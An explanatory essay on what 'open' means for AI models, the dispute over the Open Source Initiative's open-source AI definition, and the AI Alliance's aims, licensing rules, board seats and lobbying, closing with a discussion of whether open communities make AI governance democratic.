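# Open and Community Governance of AI Development: The AI Alliance and the Dispute over Open Release

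## What can be open in an AI model

A company or university that trains an AI model can keep it on its own servers and let people use it through an app, or it can publish some or all of what it made so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and change the model. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which course is right for the most capable systems. The underlying question is who should be able to build, inspect and steer advanced AI.

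The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, supports open AI development. Supporters of openness fear a concentration of power, in which a few companies or states decide what AI does, who may use it and who gains from it. Opponents fear misuse. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for more American open models but grants that users can often remove the protections from a downloaded model, and that its developer cannot recall it. The two sides do not follow the usual political lines. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Chinese president Xi Jinping calls for "open source, collaboration and sharing", while an OpenAI strategist, Dean W. Ball, warns that a world dominated by downloadable models could lead to "full AI communism".

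Part of the trouble is that a model has many parts, and people say "open" when they mean different ones.

### The parts of a model

A large language model consists mainly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they store most of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and a program to run them has a working model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets one program send requests to another. A frontier model, open or closed, is one at or near the highest general capability at a given time.

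A model's weights are the end result of a long training process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes the stages. In pre-training, the largest model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of text. Mid-training continued this with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. In post-training, the developers rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks such as search and tool use, then trained it on demonstrations. Each stage needs its own data and code, and the developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

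*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides what a developer can release into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. An "open model" comes with its architecture, final weights and basic documentation. "Open tooling" adds the code for training, running and testing the model. "Open science", the top class, also requires the training datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints.

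Weights alone are quite useful to an outsider. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that an organisation can run a downloaded model inside its own network, keep its data off other people's servers and ignore the developer's price changes. It still cannot find out what data the model was trained on, check the sources for bias or judge the copyright risk. With the training code, an outsider can test the developer's account of how training went and correct faults in the procedure. Published evaluation results show how well the model scored, and the evaluation code and data let others rerun the tests.

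Training data matters most to people who want to explain a model's behaviour. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had been studying reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, on open-weight models whose earlier training data they could not see. If that data contains the test questions, spurious rewards can raise the score as much as correct ones, and the experiment reveals little about the method. The Olmo 3 model, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data, and the team removed overlaps between the earlier training text and the data for its reinforcement learning experiments. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a model from Swiss public institutions, notes that checkpoints let researchers study when an unsafe behaviour forms during training, while the final weights show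 only that it did.

A model's openness also depends on its licence, which people tend to forget because the files download the same way under any licence. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Moonshot AI's own licence lets anyone run, modify and sell the model, but a business that hosts models for others needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. White and colleagues call a release "complete" if it includes all the parts and "open" if the licences leave people free to use them. By that test BLOOM, a language model from a grassroots research collaboration called BigScience, is not open, because its licence restricts how people may use it. Yet BLOOM is a good example of open development, in which outsiders help build a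 model and make decisions about it.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and safeguards

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A hospital might use it to teach a general model the language of its own records. Fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training. AI Central estimates that methods that adjust only a small number of parameters take hours on one high-end graphics processor.

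Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It doesn't require access to that model's weights, so a developer can distil a closed model by sending it questions and keeping the answers. Hedlin proposes that the leading closed laboratories sell the right to do this. Distillation can also happen by accident. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its maker, although they found no other provider's identity in the post-training data. They suspect the cause is text from other models, either on the web or in the reasoning examples they used.

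Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. A company that runs a closed model can use all three. When Moonshot tested rival models on its own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard caused refusals on 10 of the 80 tasks, according to Kimi K3's model card on Hugging Face. Someone who downloads a model gets its safety training but can leave off any filter, and the developer can't monitor how it is used. Fine-tuning can also undo the safety training, as Xu and colleagues state about Apertus. Before releasing it, they made copies with the refusals removed and tested them, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model can do.

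### From closed access to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system. Under gradual or staged access, the developer gives more people access over time. Hosted access lets people use the model on the developer's own service, and API access lets them build it into their own software. A downloadable model lets people download the weights, and a fully open one also includes the rest of the material.

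Actual releases do not always fit a single level of openness. Apertus 1.5 carries Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, and its data and code are public, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before they can download the weights. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) also distinguishes models that are available from models that people can use in practice. Kimi K3, for example, fills 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so most people who want it will go through a hosting company, much as they would for a closed model.

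### The dispute over "open source AI"

For ordinary software, "open source" has long meant that a program comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the definition, spent two years on an equivalent for AI and released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. Its director, Stefano Maffulli, called the process "difficult" (BigDATAwire, 2024).

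Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI system is open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". Weights alone do not qualify, whatever their licence. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Kimi K3 would fail because its licence requires large hosting businesses to ask permission first. Willison credits its developer, Moonshot, with consistently calling it "open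 weight" rather than open source.

The quarrel is about the data themselves, which a developer may in some cases describe and keep back. The Open Source Initiative sorts training data by what the law permits:

- Data that anyone may copy and pass on: the developer must share them.
- Data on public view: the developer must say where they are.
- Data that others can get from a third party, sometimes for a fee: the developer must say where and how.
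- Data that nobody may share, such as personal records: the developer must describe them in detail.

OSI's reasons for not requiring developers to publish all their training data are partly legal. All Things Open gives the example of European copyright exceptions, which allow a developer to train on protected works but not to redistribute them. A duty to publish everything would also rule out open source models built on medical data. OSI also argues that training data don't play the same role for a model as source code does for a program, because people who modify a finished model usually train it further and seldom need the original data to do so.

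Critics answer that a model whose data are secret is not open source, and that nobody can fully reproduce it or vouch for its security. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* summarizes their case. Others object to a single threshold. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro in *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that OSI should describe a spectrum.

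The two sides seem to want the data for different purposes. OSI is protecting the right to fork, which means to take a system and develop it in a new direction, and a good description of the data plus the code may well be enough for that. A description that only the developer can verify is much less useful to someone checking whether a model has memorised private records or was trained on the test questions. The hidden test questions in the Olmo 3 report are an example of this problem.

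OSI also predicted that a full-data rule would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche. That prediction now looks too pessimistic, at least for general-purpose language models. The Apertus team trained only on openly available data and honoured website owners' requests to be excluded. *K2-Horizon* came with 21.6 terabytes of training data for a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, and its developers generated roughly 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens synthetically. Still, Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are less capable than open-weight ones, and neither project helps a hospital that cannot publish its records.

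Some developers have adopted stricter rules of their own. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project on AI search agents, does not classify the research agent DR Tulu as "fully open". DR Tulu's makers published its training data and code, but they built it on another developer's open-weight model, and the data behind that model are not fully available.

### Open, transparent, democratic

Openness, transparency and democracy are distinct, though advocates of openness often use the three words together, as if one implied the others. A part of a model is open when outsiders can obtain it and may lawfully use, change and share it. A developer is transparent to the extent that outsiders can learn how it made the model and how it wants the model to behave, and can check what it tells them. Development is democratic when the people a model affects, or representatives they have chosen, can change what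 the developer builds, how the model behaves or who may have it, and can hold someone to account for the result. Open release alone does not make development democratic, because downloading a model gives a person no say over the next one.

Kimi K3's weights are open, subject to the licence, but the model is otherwise much less transparent. Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that the company withheld the training datasets and released only its method of collecting them. Moonshot alone decided what to build and on what terms to release it.

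Apertus 1.5 goes much further on both counts. Its makers published a charter of the principles the model should follow and, for the smaller of the two models, the procedure used to train it on that charter. A user who dislikes a principle can see what to change, then retrain the model. Whether this is democratic is less clear. Publicly funded institutions led the work, and 15 outside organisations tested the weights a month before release, but looking for faults does not give testers a say in the model's aims.

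Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, but it publishes the "constitution", a document of principles that it uses to train them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles make it easier for the public to understand and debate a model's values. Publishing the constitution does improve transparency, though readers cannot repeat the training to see how closely the model follows the text. The company also remains the author, and *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that commercial developers cannot claim the democratic legitimacy of a publicly mandated project.

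In 2023 Anthropic let members of the public contribute to a model's values but kept the weights. It collected principles from them and trained the model on those principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that this model did as well as the one trained on the company's own text, or better.

| Example | Open | Transparent | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Weights and some code, with licence conditions | In part: technical report, no training datasets | No |
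| Apertus 1.5 | Weights, code and data | Yes, including the charter | In part: public institutions, outside testers |
| Claude | No | In part: published constitution | No |
| Anthropic's 2023 public-input model | No | In part: published constitution | In part: public input on values |

In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed, while the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. American companies are now releasing more open-weight models. Meta published the small Muse Glimmer in August, Nvidia and Reflection released models for businesses in October, and UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* reported Amazon's first open-weight model in December. Releases that include the training data still come mainly from universities and nonprofits.

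## The AI Alliance and its stated aims

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations. The AI Alliance's launch statement lists chip makers (AMD, Intel, Cerebras), older technology companies (Dell, Oracle, Sony) and AI start-ups such as Hugging Face and Stability AI among the founding members. CERN, NASA and the US National Science Foundation also joined, as did nearly twenty universities, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which later built the K2-Horizon models.

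The leading closed developers did not join. TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI* noted that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division were missing, and Anthropic is not on the founding list either. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, saw the launch as an attempt to challenge the dominant companies. Darío Gil, who ran IBM's research laboratories, told Weiss that the past year's discussion of AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions", but did not name them when asked.

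Some observers doubted the founders' motives. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told TechTarget that a cynic would say Meta had missed its chance to lead in AI and was now getting others to sign up with it. Free models hurt companies that sell access to closed ones but help companies that sell chips, servers and consulting, so many of the founding members do have a commercial interest in them. This interest doesn't explain why CERN or NASA joined, and it has little bearing on the quality of the Alliance's tools.

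The founders did not define "open". They counted Llama 2 and BLOOM among their members' open models, although Llama 2 later failed to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition and BLOOM's licence restricts its use. The launch statement did not require members to release models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the shared tools and knowledge would help everyone "whether models are shared openly or not".

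*Our First Year*, the AI Alliance's review of 2024, reports that the group had more than 140 members in 23 countries a year after its launch. In the review, the Alliance pledged to increase its reach and impact tenfold in 2025. By mid-2026 it had 205 member organisations in 29 countries, a rise of less than half, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to one of the group's briefings. The number of projects appears to have fallen from 93 to "more than 30", though the earlier figure included projects that members ran themselves and the later one may not. The pledge is hard to check because the Alliance never explained how it would measure impact, but neither membership nor the number of projects grew close to tenfold.

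The AI Alliance is separate from the newer Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after a hack involving Hugging Face, to share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit for open-source software, now runs the newer group, and that it has more than 100 members, including Microsoft but not Meta, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Hugging Face and Dell belong to both alliances.

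### Six objectives and what came of them

The launch statement lists six objectives, worded so broadly that almost any activity would count towards one of them. Looking at what the Alliance has produced under each, and who did the work, is more useful. Many of the tools in its catalogues are members' own products.

The Alliance wanted to develop benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), other evaluation tools, and a catalogue of vetted software for safety and security. IBM's Anthony Annunziata told TechTarget at the launch that safety and trust would come first. By the end of 2024, the working group in this area had more than 230 participants from over 40 organisations. It had also published a guide to existing tools, several of them from members, such as Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian.

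In December 2024 the Alliance added a Trust and Safety Evaluation Initiative with three parts. The first is a taxonomy, a structured list of what can go wrong with an AI system, in general and in fields such as finance or health care. The Alliance aimed to have at least one working test for every entry. The second, Safety BAT, is a dashboard on Hugging Face that compares benchmarks so that a developer can cover the most risks with the fewest overlapping tests. The third is a "reference stack", a set of programs for running the tests, which the Alliance released as version 0.1. Someone building a chat assistant for patients could look up the medical risks in the taxonomy, pick suitable tests on the dashboard and run them with the stack.

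In October 2026, the AI Alliance's project list still included the reference stack, along with newer work on testing AI agents, which are programs in which a model plans and carries out a task with software tools. One of the newer projects, CUBE, is a common format for benchmarks, so that developers need to adapt each test only once. Anyone can try these projects. The Alliance's own governance rules include downloads and adoption as measures of success, but its project list has no figures for either.

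Most of these tools serve people who build applications on top of a finished model. This fits the Alliance's view that the actual risk depends on the application. For that reason, its review of 2024 objected to laws that place "undue responsibility" on the developers of the underlying models.

The Alliance's second objective was to advance open foundation models, general models that others can adapt, including "highly capable" multilingual and scientific ones. Its models so far are more specialised. The first, SemiKong, is a language model for the semiconductor industry, and another, Llamarine, is for maritime shipping. According to the AI Alliance's *Open Models and Data Projects*, SemiKong's main developers were the start-up Aitomatic, the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, the Vietnamese company FPT Software and the Alliance itself.

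The chemistry models are smaller still. One of them, SMI-TED, helps chemists predict a molecule's properties. It was trained on 91 million molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a line of text. The basic version of the model has 289 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

The Alliance describes SemiKong as "fully open" in one place and as "tuned" for its industry in another. Tuning normally starts from an existing model. If SemiKong was made this way, the "fully open" label depends on whether the makers of the earlier model published their training data, as with DR Tulu.

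**Data.** The launch objectives didn't mention training data separately, but it became one of the Alliance's two main priorities a year later. Through the Open Trusted Data Initiative, the Alliance is trying to catalogue datasets that developers can use without legal doubt. It calls a dataset "trusted" if its provenance and governance are clear. Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what people have done to it since. Governance means checking that this record and the licence are correct for the whole dataset. The checks matter because anyone can attach a permissive licence to a collection of other people's copyrighted work.

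The AI Alliance's *Contribute to the Future of AI with Open, Trusted Data!* argues that unclear provenance is one reason developers of open models seldom publish their training data. They fear that the data contain private or copyrighted material. A large stock of clean data would remove that reason and narrow the dispute over the definition of open source AI.

The initiative has produced a draft specification for describing datasets, some tools for preparing data and a catalogue. More than 150 people from over 20 organisations had joined by December 2024, when the Alliance said it hoped to cover most of the world's languages. In April 2026 its *Open Trusted Data Catalog* on Hugging Face had 38 items and the label "WIP", for work in progress. That is a small start for a catalogue with global ambitions, though some of the additions are substantial, such as the structured text of the English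 and French Wikipedias described in the Alliance's *Open Trusted Wikimedia Datasets*. The Alliance had also announced a steering committee in December 2024, but fifteen months later its *Join This Initiative!* still listed the committee as "coming soon".

The Alliance's third objective was to foster a "vibrant" range of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, by improving the software they depend on. A new chip is of little use if PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building models, runs badly on it. AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which all compete with Nvidia, had an obvious interest in this objective, and Nvidia was not a founding member. The main product is the AI Accelerator Software Ecosystem Guide, which explains which software works with which chips. The guide can help buyers choose a chip, but it does not make any chip easier to program, so the Alliance has made rather little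 progress on this objective.

The fourth objective was to build AI skills around the world and to support students and academic researchers. The Alliance and the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit, published a *Guide to Essential Competencies for AI*, which sets out what people should know about AI and how schools and employers might teach it. More than 150 people from over 25 organisations took part in the working group. The Alliance also began work with the National Science Foundation, IBM and others on a shared cloud service for academics. IBM's promise of about 100 million dollars for university research over five years, which Gil mentioned to Weiss, is a company programme rather than the Alliance's work.

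The AI Alliance's fifth objective was to inform the public and lawmakers about AI's benefits and risks and about "precision regulation", meaning rules that target particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Its *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* lists comments to two US agencies, on models with widely available weights and on misuse, and a statement against a California safety bill. The Alliance also responded to a Japanese discussion paper on AI and competition. This output is easy to verify, but how far it changed any law is harder to establish.

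The last objective was to start initiatives that encourage open development and to hold events. In 2024 the Alliance organised or took part in thirty events in ten countries, which more than 20,000 people attended. Since that figure includes events that others ran, it is a poor measure of the Alliance's own audience.

### A charity and a trade association

The Alliance began as a coalition without its own legal entity. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two American nonprofits, a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(6). These labels refer to sections of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(6) is a trade association, which can lobby freely for its members' industry.

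The charity, now called the AI Alliance Community, manages research, education and open-source projects. The AI Alliance Association, which also calls itself the Open Source AI Association, handles lobbying, industry standards and commercial practices. Their roles overlap. After a webinar in July 2026, the AI Alliance said the Association would also raise money for open-source projects and fund nonprofit work. The Alliance was also opposing bills in 2024, before the Association existed.

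The tax authorities had not approved either body when the announcement called both "registered", though most readers would take the word to imply approval. In October 2026 the AI Alliance stated on its website that both applications were still pending with the Internal Revenue Service, and the charity's was still pending at the end of November. A nonprofit can operate while it waits, but donors cannot yet be certain that gifts to the charity are deductible.

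Meta's part in the new structure is also unclear. Meta was to supply a co-chair for each board, alongside Annunziata of IBM, but in April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed both of Meta's seats as "To be announced". The Association continued to name Meta as a member that summer.

### What a project must publish

The Alliance sorts its projects by who runs them. Its own legal bodies run "managed" projects, which it used to call core projects. Member organisations run "supported" projects with some help from the Alliance, which may include marketing or safety testing. They run "member" projects entirely by themselves.

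Under the AI Alliance's governance rules, every project must disclose:

- who leads it
- how its leaders make decisions and accept contributions
- where its code, data and funding come from
- how an outsider can contribute.

Contributors keep ownership of what they submit. They confirm that they have the right to share it and license it to everyone. The rules ban confidential information from all Alliance projects and events, partly because rival companies that share secrets risk breaking competition law. Teams may hold back unfinished work, although the Alliance encourages them to release early.

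Managed projects must use standard licences, which depend on the kind of material:

| Material | Licence | Main condition for people who pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and notices, and mark changed files |
| Model weights | Apache 2.0 | The same |
| Datasets | CDLA Permissive 2.0 | Include the licence text |
| Documentation | CC BY 4.0 | Credit the author and note any changes |

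All three licences allow commercial use. A managed model therefore comes with fewer strings than Kimi K3.

The Alliance allows two exceptions to its standard terms. Its boards can grant an exception, for example over a concern about safe use. Supported projects that are foundation models may also use a wider range of licences, because many developers attach "responsible use" conditions to their models. The second exception is a sensible concession to how companies release models, but it also lets the Alliance support a model that is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, which allows no limits on the purpose of use.

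The rules are vaguer about training data. A project must disclose where its data come from, and any dataset it publishes needs an open licence. But when the Alliance describes what a typical model project would release, it lists the weights, software and documentation, not the data. A project could probably meet the Alliance's rules while disclosing less about its data than the Open Source Initiative requires.

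### How the aims have changed

Two subjects that take up much of the Alliance's work in 2026 were absent from its 2023 objectives, and one of them is AI agents for business. In June 2026 the Alliance said its community speeds up the use of specialised agents in "real-world enterprise environments". Its Open Agent Hub offers tools for building them, including Gofannon, a web application for making prototypes, and a guide to connecting agents to a company's other systems. The hub is meant to help turn impressive demonstrations into products that work every day. The change partly follows the industry, which had few useful agents when the Alliance began.

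The other new subject is sovereign AI, the idea that a country or institution should control the AI it depends on. According to the invitation, the Alliance presented a "2026 vision for sovereign, deployable AI" at its *Global AI Leadership Reception* in New Delhi in February 2026. In April the AI Alliance (2026) launched Project Tapestry, a plan to train a shared model across several countries, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. By autumn, most new posts on the Alliance's blog were about sovereign AI.

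Tapestry is a bigger change than the move into agents. In 2023 the Alliance mainly proposed to help people use and test open models that its members had already built. Tapestry would let outsiders help build the model itself, which is closer to open development. The Alliance says participants will keep control of their own data. A first technical trial took place in September, but the promised frontier model does not exist yet.

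The Alliance's tone on regulation has also sharpened. Its founders spoke of "precision regulation" and of managing risks. On its membership page in July 2026, the Alliance's trade association warned of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models" and described its opponents as well organised and well funded. The Alliance had already opposed the Californian bill in 2024 and later sent New York lawmakers a letter with much the same objections to a bill there, but the fee-paying association set up to argue against such regulation is new.

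The Association plans four kinds of work for 2026 and 2027: a publicity campaign, a series of explanatory papers, teaching sessions for Congress and federal agencies, and a policy framework for AI. Its model for the framework is the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, in which the Clinton administration asked governments in 1997 to let private companies lead the growth of online trade. The Alliance made a similar comparison in its July webinar, saying that open source AI was at its "1994 moment" and likening today's closed models to the early online services that the open internet replaced. The analogy fits the economics of access reasonably well but is weaker on safety, because the 1997 framework did not have to deal with a product that its maker cannot recall and that might help someone build a weapon.

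### The 2026 campaign

The charity and the Association share targets for 2026. They want to raise more than 100 million dollars for open data, models and agents, and to obtain 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing, equal to 10,000 graphics processors running for a year. They also want 500 organisations and 10,000 individuals contributing to open source AI, and a wider network of 250,000 people. None of the targets concerns safety, which was the Alliance's first priority in 2023.

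The AI Alliance published these numbers without running totals, so they can only be compared with its other figures. The 205 member organisations of mid-2026 are about two fifths of the 500, if the Alliance counts members and contributing organisations in the same way. At the end of 2024 its working groups had more than 1,200 collaborators, roughly an eighth of the target for contributors, though that number may have risen considerably since. There is no comparable figure for the money or the donated computing.

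The Association also planned an event in Washington for autumn 2026 on the role of open source and open science in American leadership in AI models. As of 30 November, the AI Alliance's blog had no report of it. The blog had covered a meetup in New York on 7 October and the Alliance's activities during the week of the United Nations General Assembly, so it would probably have covered the Washington event too. The Association may have postponed the event or held it without publishing a write-up.

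## Does broad participation make AI governance democratic?

The AI Alliance could reach its target of 10,000 contributors and still give them little influence over what its members build or which laws it lobbies for. Whether their participation would count as democratic depends on the definition of "democratic", a word AI companies use in several senses.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that AI laboratories use the phrase for four goals:

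- wider use: more people can use AI tools
- wider development: more people can help to design and build them
- shared profits: the money that AI earns reaches more people
- shared decisions: the people AI affects can influence whether, how and by whom it is built, used and released.

Progress towards one goal often brings no progress towards the others. ChatGPT let a great many people use AI without giving them any part in building it. BLOOM widened participation in development, since more than 1,000 volunteers built it over a year, but they were AI developers, and the wider public had no say in choosing them. The Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing profits, would require a company that adopted it to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. The company could meet this requirement while keeping all its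 models closed.

The goals can also conflict, because the public may decide democratically against wider use. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and someone could use it to find new poisons. A well-informed public might restrict it to licensed laboratories and share the resulting medicines widely.

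For this reason, Seger and colleagues put shared decisions first. They argue that wider use and development are good only to the extent that the people affected want them, and that anyone who means only that more people have access to a tool should call this "broad accessibility". Their point about terminology seems right. But a public vote can be ill-informed or unfair to a minority, so how people reach a decision matters as well as who takes part.

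Emad Mostaque, who ran the start-up Stability AI, defended the open release of its image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of powerful technology. That is a reason to spread control over AI, but it leaves open who should decide on a release with such high stakes, and Stability AI was also unelected. When it launched Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance (2026) similarly said that open-weight models have widened access, but that the institutions that make them still tend to decide on the training data, the objectives and the evaluation.

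### The argument for community governance

The argument for governing AI through an open community has three premises:

1. The people whom AI affects should have a say in how it is built and governed.
2. An open community, which anyone can join, gives them that say.
3. The community's decisions bind the companies and institutions that build AI.

Few people deny that those affected by AI should have a say in how it is governed. Rose (2026), who works at IBM but was writing in a personal capacity, complains in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the industry is building the future without the people it is meant for. It is harder to say which decisions those people should have a say in. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think the moral case is strongest when a decision harms or benefits third parties, they cannot easily opt out, and the effects are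 large enough to justify the expense of consulting them. The release of a frontier model's weights probably meets all three conditions, because someone who never uses the model could still be the victim of a cyberattack that it made easier. Engineers can choose a common format for benchmarks among themselves, because that decision doesn't meet the conditions.

An obvious objection is that elected governments exist for this purpose, and many people seem to agree. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the EPFL AI Center at a technical university in Lausanne, includes a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland on who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI. The Swiss government came first with 31%, independent oversight bodies had 17% and technology companies 6%, while 27% of respondents did not know. Only about a tenth of the people who received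 the questionnaire answered it, so the figures are rough. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments are slow, that some are undemocratic, and that AI crosses borders. Those are good reasons for companies to consult the public as well, but they don't give a community of developers a mandate to speak for the public.

It is much more doubtful that an open community gives affected people their say. Anyone may join, but those who do differ from those who don't, and Seger and colleagues warn that a process with self-selected participants may have only a weak claim to legitimacy. The Swiss organisers could measure this effect because they also invited the survey's respondents to a citizens' assembly, and 177 volunteered. Of all respondents, 44.0% had a university-level education, compared with 49.2% of the volunteers. The share who placed themselves on the political right was 11.2% among all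 respondents and 6.8% among the volunteers.

Those differences are modest, but the volunteers only had to give up four days. Contributing to an AI project usually requires technical skill and often an employer who allows the time, so the differences there are probably much larger. The AI Alliance defines a "collaborator" as someone who contributes substantively to a project, and specifies that collaborators "are not just users". A nurse whose hospital adopts an AI tool is therefore outside the community unless she helps build it.

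The idea that a community's decisions bind those who build AI is weaker still. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging how much power a public process has:

- L0: a company or government decides alone.
- L1: the process produces advice, which the authority interprets as it likes.
- L2: the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance.
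- L3: the authority cannot veto the decision.
- L4: binding processes start automatically when a given condition is met, for example before the release of a new model.
- L5: democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run.

A high level doesn't make a process democratic if the people taking part don't represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its power to overrule the company on individual social media posts, but Meta did not design the Board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they can only advise the company.

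An open-source community can decide what goes into its own next release, but it cannot bind a company that takes the code, because anyone who dislikes a decision can fork it. The ability to fork also protects dissenters inside the project. Competition law makes it harder still for the AI Alliance to bind its members. The Alliance's standard notice for formal meetings reminds members that taking part does not commit them to use any technology or to restrict the use or sale of any. Rival companies that jointly agreed to hold back a dangerous model might be breaking the law, so a coalition of companies is poorly placed to impose that kind of decision on its members.

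### Seats, votes and dues in the AI Alliance

Each of the Alliance's two legal bodies has a board, which decides on finance, legal matters and the overall programme. The boards, or people they delegate to, also approve the managed and supported projects. A steering committee advises on strategy and oversees the projects as a group. The operations committee brings in new projects and, with the leaders of the working groups, decides which licences to accept. Project leaders make the daily technical decisions.

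In late November 2026 the AI Alliance listed five people on the charity's board:

- Yann LeCun, the Alliance's chief science adviser and chairman of the start-up AMI Labs
- Christopher Nguyen, chief executive of Aitomatic, one of the companies behind SemiKong
- Rebecca Weiss, executive director of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks
- Greg Lindahl, chief technology officer of Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages many developers train on
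- Jose Plehn, chief executive of the data company BrightQuery.

The page listed no members of the trade association's board. In August the AI Alliance had listed IBM's Anthony Annunziata as chairman of the charity's board and as the only member of the Association's. In April the Association's board also included Nguyen and Sean Hughes of the software company ServiceNow, and the Alliance was reserving a seat on the charity's board for the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The Alliance did not explain these changes on the page. The Association may well have directors, but the public could not have learned from the website who they were.

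All the directors listed in 2026 came from companies or from organisations that supply data and benchmarks. None came from a trade union, a consumer group or a patients' association. The April biographies describe Hughes and Nguyen as members of the steering committee, but the leadership page does not list the full committee. The Alliance's governance summary describes what the boards do, but not who appoints their members or can remove them.

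Companies can buy influence over the Association's policy work. AI Alliance's *A vibrant, competitive, open AI industry* lists four tiers of membership, without prices:

| Tier | Influence on policy | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | A seat on the policy steering committee | Named anchor sponsor, supported projects, working group leads |
| Gold | A vote for the policy committee | Named logo sponsor at all events, one supported project, working group leads |
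| Silver, for companies with more than 100 people | None listed | Baseline benefits only |
| Start-ups, small businesses and industry-aligned nonprofits | None listed | Baseline benefits only |

Every tier includes working groups, publicity, logo placement, publishing and attendance at events. Trade associations commonly sell seats this way, and companies that pay for a lobbying campaign can reasonably expect to direct it. But the benefits listed for a small start-up, the kind of business that advocates of openness often say they are defending, do not include a vote on what the Association tells Congress.

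People who belong to no member organisation may contribute code, data or documentation and join working groups. The rules count an AI agent's contributions as the work of the person who oversees it. Decisions in managed projects are supposed to be "community-driven", so a regular contributor may gain real influence over a tool. But the rules do not give outsiders a vote on the boards or the policy committee, and only a member organisation can govern a supported project.

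The Alliance therefore does reasonably well at widening use and, for its own tools, development, but it does little to share decisions with the public. Its lobbying would rate L0 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues. The lack of public say hardly matters for a group that makes benchmarks and data catalogues, but it matters more when the Association argues for laws that apply to everyone, because it then speaks for the companies that fund it.

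### Consulting a sample of the public

Organisers can avoid most self-selection by inviting a sample of the population. The best-documented attempt to shape a model's values this way is an exercise Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail.

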